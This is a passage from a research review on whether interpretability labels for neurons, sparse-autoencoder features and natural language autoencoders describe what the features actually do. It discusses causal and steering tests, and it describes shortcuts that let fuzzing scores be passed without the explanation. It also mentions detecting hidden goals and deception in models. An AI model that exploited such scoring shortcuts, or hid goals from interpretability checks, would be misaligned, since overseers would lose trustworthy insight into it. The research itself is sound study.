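Most of the AI explanations in these experiments were arguments several sentences long. A typical feature label names a pattern in a few words without arguing for it, so it has little room for citations, statistics or a cleverly reframed question. The effects of longer arguments are more relevant to sites that show full-sentence labels or let users defend their choices.

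The neuroscience experiments are closer to voting on labels, because a single phrase changed people's judgments. A comparable label might be "causal reasoning in scientific discourse" for a feature that is active on the word "because". Both descriptions fit passages from scientific papers, but the longer one sounds like a discovery. The preference for empty names suggests that voters may also be satisfied with "abstract relational concepts" because it sounds like an explanation, although it hardly predicts when the feature is active.

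Cai and colleagues' experiment most resembles voting on a feature page, since its judges saw both a claim and some evidence. The judges resisted explanations that belonged to another question but often accepted specific, plausible ones that the picture contradicted. Voters on a feature page have a harder task when a label is too broad, because the top-activating passages don't contradict it.

Expertise probably protects people less when they judge feature labels. Neuroscientists could see that the brain scans were irrelevant, and Fan and colleagues' participants distinguished right from wrong answers much better when they relied on their own knowledge. But nobody knows beforehand what a particular feature does. An interpretability researcher knows how labels tend to fail, which helps, but may also be hoping to find a feature for deception. Scurich and Shniderman's results suggest that such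 a researcher would be less critical of a label that described a feature that way.

In OpenAI's 2023 project, people preferred the neuron explanations with higher automated scores, which suggests that wording doesn't completely override accuracy. But the explanations that fit better may also have been better written, so this result can't show whether people were responding to accuracy or fluency. To find out, researchers could show voters pairs of labels that equally fit the passages that activate a feature most strongly, but only one of which also predicts its weaker activity, and vary which label is more fluent.

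## Whether highly ranked explanations survive causal tests

Nobody has run a causal test on explanations ranked by votes. Researchers have tested rankings based on automated scores or on how closely a feature's activity follows a concept. These tests are relevant to votes because people in OpenAI's 2023 project preferred explanations with higher automated scores. If high-scoring explanations fail causal tests, explanations with many votes probably often fail too. But votes and scores agree only partly, so votes might predict the results of causal tests better or worse than scores do.

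### Swapping one year for another

Huang and colleagues set the pattern for these tests with a study of neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, using explanations and scores from OpenAI's project. Their causal test is the interchange intervention described earlier. To test a neuron explained as "years", a researcher runs the model on a base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", but gives the neuron the value it had on a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is". The swap succeeds if the answer changes from 2024 to 2001.

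Let M(s) be the model's run on the source prompt s, let M_{a←z}(b) be its run on the base prompt b with neuron a set to z, and let τ read off the answer. The explanation then claims that, for every pair of prompts,

τ(M_{a←z}(b)) = τ(M(s)).

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which this equation holds.

A single neuron rarely carries a whole concept, so Huang and colleagues also swapped many neurons together. To calculate IIA@K, they ranked the neurons by how confidently a method linked each one to the concept, swapped the top K percent, and measured accuracy. A layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 of these neurons, so K = 1 means swapping 64. At K = 100 the whole layer is swapped, so every ranking gives the same result. A good ranking therefore reaches high accuracy at a small K.

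### High scores but weak explanations

Huang and colleagues first checked how accurately explanations predicted when neurons were active. Only about 1,700 of the 300,000 neurons had explanations with an automated score of at least 0.8, and they sampled 300 of these. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the strings that its explanation covered (precision), and the explanation covered 50% of the strings that activated the neuron (recall). The average F1 was 0.56. When explanations were paired with random neurons, F1 was zero, so the explanations did contain information about their neurons, but they were also wrong very often. For example, a neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was active in a sentence about Wednesday and in one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but inactive on "Thursday".

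The automated score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1 in this group, so it didn't help to find the better explanations. This suggests that the score can't rank explanations that already score highly. It doesn't show that the score is useless over all neurons, because all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a range this narrow weakens any correlation.

Huang and colleagues point out that a bad explanation can get a perfect score because the five random passages used to compute each score seldom include a counterexample. For instance, if a neuron is active only on "2000", the explanation "year 2000 and 2001" gets a lower score only if one of those passages contains "2001".

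For the causal test, the researchers chose four concepts that together appear in 27% of the explanations: numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital. They compared three rankings of the neurons:

- a random order;
- the automated scores of explanations that mention the concept;
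- activation correlation, meaning how active a neuron was on tokens that express the concept and how inactive on the other tokens in the test prompts.

On most tasks, neurons ranked highly by explanation score had about as much effect as random ones. Numbers were the exception, but even there explanation scores did far worse than activation correlation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest activation correlation accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

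The ranking that worked was also based on activity alone. So a neuron's activity can contain a good deal of information about its causal role, and GPT-4 lost much of that information when it summarised a few passages in a sentence. The comparison somewhat favours activation correlation, which used the same prompts as the causal test. Some concepts also appeared in few explanations. Only 0.3% of explanations were about time expressions, so even the top 1% of the ranking for that concept probably included many neurons with unrelated explanations. The scores did best on numbers, the concept that the most explanations mentioned (13%).

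Neurons may be the wrong unit to explain. Huang and colleagues never found a task in which changing one neuron changed the model's answer in the predicted way. Explanations of SAE features should be more likely to pass causal tests, since researchers designed SAEs to separate concepts that neurons mix.

### What a feature responds to and what it promotes

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared labels for SAE features from Neuronpedia with labels based on what each feature does to the output. A language model had written the Neuronpedia labels from top-activating examples.

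One of their features shows why the two can differ. It is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A voter who saw only the passages would probably choose "business competition" and would not expect steering to produce text about war.

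The researchers tried two ways of writing labels from a feature's effects. The first, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final internal state into a score for each token. If **v** is the feature's direction and W the matrix, the scores are

**w** = W · LayerNorm(**v**),

where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step. GPT-4o mini receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, and writes a label. This is quick, but it ignores everything that later layers do with the feature. The second method, TokenChange, amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 random snippets of text, records which tokens' scores change most on average, and gives those to GPT-4o mini.

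Each label then faced two tests. In the activation test, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with each of two random features. A judge model read the label and picked which of the three sets of texts matched it. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

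For features in the main internal representation of Google's Gemma-2-2B, the judge picked the right texts for 49% of the Neuronpedia labels, 57% of the VocabProj labels and 55% of the TokenChange labels. If the judge recognised some labels with certainty and guessed on the rest, it recognised about 24% of the Neuronpedia labels and about 35% of the VocabProj labels. The judge's own mistakes could have lowered these numbers, but the test was lenient, because even a vague label may fit one text better than two unrelated ones.

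In the activation test, the order was usually reversed. For neurons in a chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, 86% of the labels based on top-activating examples passed, compared with 71% of the VocabProj labels. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests, so a label doesn't have to give up one kind of accuracy to gain the other, as long as someone supplies the evidence about effects.

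Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features. The labels were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For 23%, the effect-based label was a broader version of the other, and for 23% the two labels described different but compatible aspects of the feature. All of these labels had passed both tests, so ordinary labels probably agree less often.

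Some features have no top-activating examples because nothing in the site's text collection activates them. The researchers wrote prompts for these "dead" features using the tokens that each one promotes. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the main internal representation, often with a single token. Voters would have had no activating examples to judge for such a feature, although its effects could be observed.

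### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each feature one score for its connection to the input and another for its effect on the output. Both start from ℓ, the 20 tokens that the feature most directly promotes. The input score is the share of its top-activating tokens that also appear in ℓ. To get the output score, the researchers amplify the feature strongly after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the token in ℓ that the model now ranks highest. If this token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of |V| tokens, they calculate

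P = (1 − r/|V|) × p.

The output score is the amount by which amplification raises P.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. It is active on "primary", which is also the top token it promotes. Moderate steering has little visible effect, and strong steering makes the model write "school school school", as though it had just read "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. It promotes forms of "hair", and the right amount of steering produces a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess.

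The "primary" feature would mislead even a careful voter. A Neuronpedia page would show passages about "primary" and a list of promoted tokens that seemed to confirm the label, but the list would poorly predict the feature's effect, as is often the case in early layers.

Arad and colleagues measured 100 features from every layer of two Gemma models and found that features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of each model, features mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and in between both scores were low. This does not mean that accurate activation labels are usually causally wrong, because the input score measures whether a feature promotes the same tokens that activate it. A feature that is active on "trade" and promotes "war" would have an input score of zero but could still be labeled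 accurately.

The output score is more directly useful because it identifies features that can steer the model's output. Arad and colleagues tested this on AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges whether steered text contains the intended concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score runs from 0 to 2. When they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, the average AxBench score rose from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to the lower scores in the original AxBench study. Under either comparison, many features with reasonable labels had little useful effect on the output.

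### A label that fits only part of the range

A label can also describe a feature's effect accurately at only some strengths. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature of the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The passages that activated it most strongly were statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" while adding different multiples of the feature's direction.

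| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

If the label describes the feature's effects, amplifying the feature should not make disclaimers less common. But they became much rarer, and the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, once describing itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". A serious weakness of this result is that most of the amplified answers were partly broken. Only 12 of 96 avoided heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

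Suppressing a Gemma-2-2B feature with a similar label gave cleaner text. At a strength of −200, disclaimers fell from 97% to 61% of answers, while the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%. Nearly 90% of these answers were free of heavy repetition. But this is weaker evidence against the label, since suppressing a disclaimer feature should reduce disclaimers, and the label only omits what would replace them.

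Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 Qwen features most associated with this style of writing and found no other coherent switch. They don't conclude that such switches are rare, because steering had already damaged the text at the strengths where a switch might have appeared.

### Activation labels that do predict steering

The main evidence on the other side comes from a May 2026 study, *Steering LLMs?*, in which Jørgensen and Hansen used activations alone to find labels that also described a feature's effects. They took their labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For every post and feature, they calculated the share of tokens on which the feature was active. They then looked for features that were often active on posts with a given tag but rarely on other posts. They scored feature-tag pairs with an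 F1 score, adjusted to make rare and common tags comparable, and kept the 50 best pairs for each forum.

Their full method also had a causal step, which removed features with a low output score, as defined by Arad and colleagues. When steering Gemma-2-9B on several forums' topics, the full method scored about as well on AxBench as LoRA, a way of retraining a model that takes relatively little compute. Performance fell only modestly when they left out the causal step.

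The steered text often clearly matched the labels. With the "alcohol" feature amplified, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. With the "dinosaur" feature amplified, it suggested names like "Jurassic Jigs" for a video channel about applying to graduate school.

Several of the study's design choices made success more likely. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the best of 20 steering strengths for each feature, whereas the original AxBench study used one strength for all features. They also tuned their method by checking how well its labels predicted steering, so the method did use causal evidence indirectly. But they tuned it on only one layer and seven of the eleven forums, and it also worked on the other layer and on forums they hadn't used for tuning. It failed on Llama-3.1-8B, which they could not steer well.

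Simpler labels don't fully explain the result either. The researchers repeated the steering test on the features their method had selected, replacing the Stack Exchange tags with the original Neuronpedia labels. These features still did better than randomly chosen ones with Neuronpedia labels, even without the causal step. So features whose activity closely follows a recognisable topic seem more likely to push the model towards that topic.

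### How closely the two kinds of accuracy are related

Jørgensen and Hansen's features steered better than random ones even without the causal step, so activation accuracy and causal accuracy must be positively correlated, at least for broad topics in the layers they tested. But they selected features so strictly that even a weak correlation could have produced this result.

The selection arithmetic used earlier for votes shows how much this matters. Suppose both kinds of accuracy are normally distributed and someone selects on activation accuracy alone. The table gives the expected causal accuracy of the selected items, in standard deviations above average. The last column uses 131,000 features because the SAEs in the study have that many.

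| Correlation | Best of 5 | Top 50 of 131,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 1.09 |
| 0.45 | 0.52 | 1.63 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because real distributions are unlikely to be normal so far from the average. But it shows how a correlation of 0.3 could produce a good set of features for steering and still be of little help to voters choosing among five labels.

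*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring this directly. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models and scored each SAE on how well a language model could use its labels to predict which passages activate the features, and on how well the features steered on AxBench. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.30, so if you pick two SAEs at random, the one with better labels also steers better about 65% of the time. If the scores were normally distributed, this would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.45.

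The Kendall correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.54 among the SAEs with the fewest active features per token, but slightly negative in the two groups with the most. The correlation also disappeared when Wang and colleagues kept only features that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token. They take this as a sign that interpretability doesn't matter for the best steering features. But some of the drop is expected, because selecting features that steer well leaves less variation in steering to explain.

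By contrast, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reported a weak negative correlation between activation-based scores and an intervention-based score, according to Arad and colleagues. Differences in what the studies compared help reconcile these results.

| Study | What it compared | Link between activation evidence and causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Neurons, by explanation score | Almost none, except for numbers |
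| Huang and colleagues | Neurons, by activation correlation | Strongly positive |
| Wang and colleagues | Whole SAEs | Weakly positive |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Features that fit a topic best, against random ones | Positive |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Different labels for the same features | Usually negative |

Most of these studies compared different neurons, features or SAEs, whereas voters compare several labels for one feature. Only Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels for the same feature, and the labels that better predicted activity usually predicted effects worse. Their figures are averages over two kinds of label, so they don't give a correlation for individual features. It is also possible that when two labels are written from the same passages, one predicts both activity and effects better than the other. But the positive results for features and SAEs are no reason to expect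 voters to choose the causally accurate label.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that activity on ordinary text does not generally determine what an intervention will do, which is also a reason not to rely on a correlation found in one setting. In one of their examples, a model stores the same number twice and uses only the second copy. The first copy predicts the output perfectly, but changing it has no effect. Ordinary text can't reveal this, because the copies always change together.

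Guo and colleagues found a real case in Gemma-2-9B. The model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a statistical method ranked first by activity hardly changed that probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the model's internal state only a quarter as much. They picked this example afterwards to illustrate their point, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

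Their broader test covered four language models and eleven tasks. For each feature, they used the relationship between its activity and the model's output to predict whether removing it would make the right answer more or less likely. The predicted direction was right in only 17% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. This is worse than chance mainly because the method used only the final token and often predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small internal changes, were right in 91% to 97% of cases. These tests didn't involve written labels, but they suggest that a ranking based on activity can fail even when no information is lost in putting it into words.

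### When a successful intervention is misleading

So far, interventions have served as the standard that labels have to meet. They can also give the wrong answer. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, show this with a model whose internal state is just three numbers. The model's output is the sum of the second and third:

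g(h) = h₂ + h₃.

The state is (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B, so the output is 1 for A and 0 for B. The third number causes this difference. The first number also differs between A and B, but it doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output, but it is zero on both inputs.

A researcher now proposes that the difference lies in the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The feature's value is the dot product of v and the state, which is √2 for A and 0 for B. Giving B the value from A means adding √2 × v, or (1, 1, 0), to B's state. B's state becomes (1, 1, 0) and the output becomes 1, as for A.

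The swap succeeds by the standard of the year test, even though the third number, which normally produces the difference, is still zero. The proposed feature took the difference from a number that doesn't affect the output and wrote it into one that the model wasn't using. Swapping the numbers one at a time shows this, because only swapping the third changes B's output to 1.

The example simplifies a case that Makelov and others described in 2024. Lamsiyah and colleagues don't claim that SAE features usually behave this way. But the example means a label could predict an intervention's effect perfectly and still be wrong about how the model works without the intervention.

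Conversely, removing a route that a model normally uses may change nothing if the model has another route to the same answer. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a possible case in Qwen. Suppressing any one of three related features left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When they suppressed all three, 7 of 72 answers kept the form of a recipe or a set of instructions but filled it with meaningless codes. Random changes of about the same size did this in 6 of 2,400 answers, and suppressing five other sets of three features never did. Someone who suppressed the features one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered for these tasks.

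Removing a feature and steering with it can give conflicting results. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy model in which the true concepts were known. Of the 22 features that seemed to match a concept, 2 in a well-trained SAE and 17 in a badly trained one never became active when that concept was present, so removing them had no effect. Yet steering with some of these inactive features strongly changed the matching concept. The toy model had stored some pairs of concepts as opposite directions, so a feature that is active only for one concept in a pair can still produce the other when steered in the opposite direction. A small check on GPT-2 found one inactive feature among seven matches, too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

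The strength of an intervention is another source of error. Too little steering makes a causally accurate label look wrong, while too much breaks the text. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen strongly amplified a feature labelled "metaphysical questions", 89% of the answers were word loops or nonsense. Philosophical vocabulary seemed to disappear, which would count against the label if the text were intact. Less obvious damage can escape the usual automatic checks, which found no problems at some settings where the model's vocabulary had shrunk to about a third of its normal variety.

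Guo and colleagues measured how quickly gradient-based predictions fail as steering gets stronger. When they steered by as much as a feature's highest observed activity, the gradient still predicted the direction of the effect for nearly all features. At five times that level, the predicted size was off by more than half for most features. A feature never reaches such values on ordinary text, so its effects there may be weak evidence of its usual role. Testing each label at several strengths within the feature's normal range would avoid much of this problem, though some features may have no visible effect in that range.

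The SAE itself can also contaminate the result. It reconstructs the model's internal state imperfectly, so replacing the real state with an edited reconstruction changes two things at once. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding the reconstruction error back. If h is the original state, D the SAE's matrix of feature directions, and z and z′ the feature values before and after the edit, the new state should be

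h′ = h + D(z′ − z).

Only the edit then separates the two runs.

How much these problems matter depends on what someone wants from a label. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing an internal state makes the model refuse, researchers know only that the change causes refusal on the prompts they tried. They don't know whether the model normally refuses in this way, or whether the same change would stop a new kind of attack. A user who only wants the model to refuse more often could rely on a label that passed such a test under similar conditions, but an auditor who wants to know why the model refused a particular request would also need to rule out other mechanisms.

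## Whether automated scores and model-written explanations avoid the problem

Since votes are an uncertain guide to faithfulness, a site could rank explanations by automated score instead. A high score is good evidence of faithfulness only if it depends on the explanation, and if an explanation of a meaningless feature couldn't score as high just as easily. Recent studies have found problems with both conditions.

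### How a fuzzing score is computed

In fuzzing, a language model checks marked tokens against an explanation. For the GPT-2 small features that Chen studied on Neuronpedia, each score took four steps:

1. A program collects 20 passages on which the feature is active and five on which it is not. Each active passage is a window of 17 tokens around the feature's peak, so the peak usually falls on the ninth token, in the centre.
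2. The program marks some tokens in every passage. In an active passage, it marks each token where the feature reaches at least 30% of its maximum for that passage. An inactive passage has no such tokens, so the program picks positions with a random-number generator.
3. A language model reads the explanation and a marked passage, and answers whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The right answer is "yes" for active passages and "no" for inactive ones.
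4. The score is the balanced accuracy,

BA = ½ × (share of active passages with a "yes" + share of inactive passages with a "no").

Averaging the two shares keeps a model from scoring well by always answering "yes". Such a model would be right on 20 of the 25 passages, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

### High scores without the explanation

Chen found that the marks alone are enough to work out most of the answers. Active passages almost always have a mark on the ninth token, because the program centres each passage on its peak. Inactive passages almost never do, because the program restarts its random-number generator each time, so it keeps picking the same positions. They also have more marks, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 for active passages.

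Chen compared two simple rules with the stored answers of the language models, using 1,001 runs for 500 randomly chosen features.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer "yes" if the ninth token has a mark | 0.979 |
| Answer "yes" unless the passage has the number of marks used for inactive passages | 0.969 |
| Language models with the explanation | 0.838 |

Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code and had to infer which version the site had used. If the positions in inactive passages were random each time, the ninth-token rule would score only 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. The main finding doesn't depend on this inference, because the counting rule doesn't use those positions.

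Other scoring programs have similar flaws. EleutherAI's current software no longer centres the passages by default, but it marks the same position in every inactive passage, and a rule based on that position scores 0.978. OpenAI's 2023 files list each neuron's five strongest passages first. Predicting activity throughout those five passages and nowhere else gives an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activity of 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the explanations. GPT-4 did not see this order, so it could not have exploited it. But the result shows that a crude rule can beat the predictions used to calculate OpenAI's scores, and people's preferences in that project tracked those scores.

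The language models on Neuronpedia may not have used the shortcuts either. Chen found 16 passages per model where the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer. Each of three models correctly answered "yes" to nine or ten of the 11 active passages, and all three correctly rejected the five inactive ones. But this is a tiny sample, and the models were somewhat more accurate on features where the counting rule also worked better, so they may have partly used the number of marks.

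Even if scoring models did take a shortcut that ignores the explanation, the effect on a contest between rival explanations would be limited. The shortcut gives every explanation of a feature the same score, so it can't favour a fluent one. But if a model followed it on half the passages, the expected score gap between a good and a bad explanation would halve, and chance would decide the winner more often.

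### What the explanations add

Chen removed the position shortcut by cutting 64-token windows from ordinary web text, so that the feature's peak could fall anywhere in the window. The scorer, Jev, is a commercial model that chooses among fixed options instead of writing text. It predicted the feature's activity on each token. Across 49 features, its predictions had an average correlation with the actual activity of 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with explanations shuffled between features. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, scored 0.194 and 0.019. The explanations therefore contain information about when features are active, and a scorer can use it.

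Jev's scores were higher on Neuronpedia's stored passages, at 0.478, but the features ranked in a similar order in both sets (rank correlation 0.73). Chen's test did not show that the shortcut changes which features rank highest, though with 49 features and one scorer, it couldn't rule out a modest change.

The automated scores were less reliable for choosing between explanations of one feature, which is the voters' task. Chen used Jev to score all 105 explanations that Neuronpedia listed for the 49 features. The explanation that scored best on the stored passages also scored best on the natural ones for 36 features, compared with about 24 expected by chance. But when Chen split a set of passages in half, the top-scoring explanation differed between the halves for 25% to 31% of features. Scores from a handful of passages are noisy, like a handful of votes, but their noise is easier to reduce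 because a site can add passages more easily than it can find voters, and earlier scores don't affect the scores for new passages.

### Good scores for models that have learned nothing

Even without the shortcuts, it would still be unclear what a high score means. Heap and colleagues tested whether a model needs to have learned anything for its features to score well. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers of the same average and spread, trained SAEs on the randomized models, and had a language model label and score the features.

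For the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap between the two versions was wider in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared, even if the word was repeated. Scores then fell to about chance, so the scoring model could not find patterns in noise.

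Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network preserves patterns that are already in the text. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a long list with few non-zero entries, such as one entry for each word, and D contains a direction for each entry. A random layer W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z.

The list z stays the same even though the directions have changed, so an SAE may still recover it. Real networks also contain steps that are not simple multiplications, but small simulations suggested that these steps can preserve such patterns or even make them clearer. Consistent with this account, features in random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas features in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

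A high score for a random model can be correct. If a feature is active only on "vote", the label "the word 'vote'" has perfect activation accuracy, even though the model has learned nothing about voting. But it would be a mistake to infer from the score that the feature does something useful in the model. Voters would probably make the same mistake, since annotators found clear patterns in random directions in BERT.

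Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made part of the SAE random instead. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder contains the features' directions. In one version, they kept the directions close to their random starting points during training. GPT-4o-mini then wrote explanations for 200 features and used the explanations to predict which passages would activate each feature. Its predictions were right 88% of the time, compared with 90% when the SAE was fully trained.

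They also tested how well the single best feature could identify a concept, such as the topic of a news story, and how cleanly a swap of feature values could edit a fact. A clean edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. These are the results for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B:

| Version of the SAE | Identifying a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|
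| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random starting points | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that their random versions match trained SAEs. Their headline figures use the best random version for each test, and no single version did as well on everything. In the paper's significance tests, the fully trained SAE was better in 41 of 60 comparisons on these two tasks.

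"Near random" also overstates how random the directions were. The researchers required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction can meet this requirement and still have a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any target, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the SAE could still learn a lot. Its encoder was also free to learn when each feature should be active, which is what the labels describe. When the researchers fixed the encoder instead, only about 30% of features had explanations that scored above 0.7.

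The results show that a good score doesn't prove that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues present them as a criticism of current tests, not of SAEs in general. The criticism also applies to the causal test, since SAEs with random parts could edit facts too. For that test, the researchers trained a filter to choose which features to swap instead of using labels, so an SAE could pass even if all its labels were wrong.

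### Explanations that have to rebuild the model's state

A newer method makes the test of an explanation part of training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied it to several Claude models developed by their employer, Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's whole internal state at one token, rather than a single feature, and it has two parts:

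- The **verbalizer** is a copy of the model that receives the internal state in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
- The **reconstructor** is a copy of the model's earlier layers that receives only this text and tries to rebuild the original state.

If h is the original state, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average state, the measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

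FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖².

An FVE of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means the text was no more useful than always guessing the average. The Claude NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. According to Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural language autoencoders*, the explanations also became more informative as reconstruction improved.

This measure doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on summaries by Claude, which had read a passage and guessed what a model would be thinking at the end of it. They then penalized the verbalizer for straying far from its initial way of writing. The explanations are readable mostly because the verbalizer learned to imitate plausible guesses. Jacovi and Goldberg's text generator has the same weakness because it imitates human-written justifications,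 although an NLA's text must also help to rebuild the state.

### Can a false description rebuild the right state?

In their philosophical critique *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the method tests the wrong thing. They distinguish between identifying a state and describing what it does. Their example is an explanation that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor might be able to rebuild the state from the words alone, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing without lowering the score.

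An experiment on the open model Qwen2.5-7B supports part of this argument. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) trained one NLA from Claude's usual guesses and another from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. Claude then judged whether the NLAs' claims about the text were accurate.

| Initial guesses | Final FVE | Accurate claims at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.70 | 7.6% |
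| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The state could be rebuilt from almost entirely false explanations nearly as well as from the usual ones. One likely reason is that even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the end of the passage, reached an FVE of 0.67. Training also reduced the share of the usual NLA's claims that were right, which was 21% at the start.

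The same researchers found that training can remove useless text. They added a sentence to every initial guess saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and it was gone within 100 of about 780 training steps. The explanations had a length limit, so the sentence took up space that could have gone to text that helped reconstruction. Training therefore tends to remove claims that add nothing, but it can keep false claims that help the reconstructor.

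Qwen2.5-7B is small, and Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more accurate. About 64% of its claims about a passage's theme were right, but only 24% of those about specific details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for recurring themes and check them by other means. They also found that deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Šekrst and Geld reply that false claims close to the subject mattered more to reconstruction than unrelated ones, which suggests reconstruction depends on a claim's closeness to the subject rather than its truth. All of these claims were about the text, so the test does not show whether claims about the model's reasoning were true.

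### The edited rhyme and other causal checks

The main evidence that NLA explanations can be faithful comes from interventions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's explanation of the model's state at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two rebuilt states to the model's real state at that point. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

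Replacing the whole state with the rebuilt one had no effect on Opus 4.6. It worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning. The mixed result may mean that Opus plans at another layer or spreads the plan over several tokens.

The rhyme test result could have a simpler explanation, since a push towards "mouse" could make the model write "mouse" whatever it was planning. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference, Opus gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it can't have simply promoted them. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt,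 and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld accept that these states affect the output, but point out that steering established this, not the reconstruction score. They also doubt that the second experiment reveals a belief about rewards, since a representation of the instructions might respond the same way. The reconstructor can turn any two texts into a steering direction, so a direction made from "rabbit" and "mouse" might have worked even if the verbalizer had never mentioned rabbits. A better control would be to edit claims known to be false and check whether those edits have less effect.

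A discovery about Claude's training data is more persuasive. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the NLA explanations mentioned that language long before the model switched to it. The researchers therefore suspected, and then found, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The explanations were useful because they led to a claim the researchers could check against the training data. Šekrst and Geld's strongest point is that such independent checks are often unavailable for the hidden goals and deception that safety researchers most want to detect.

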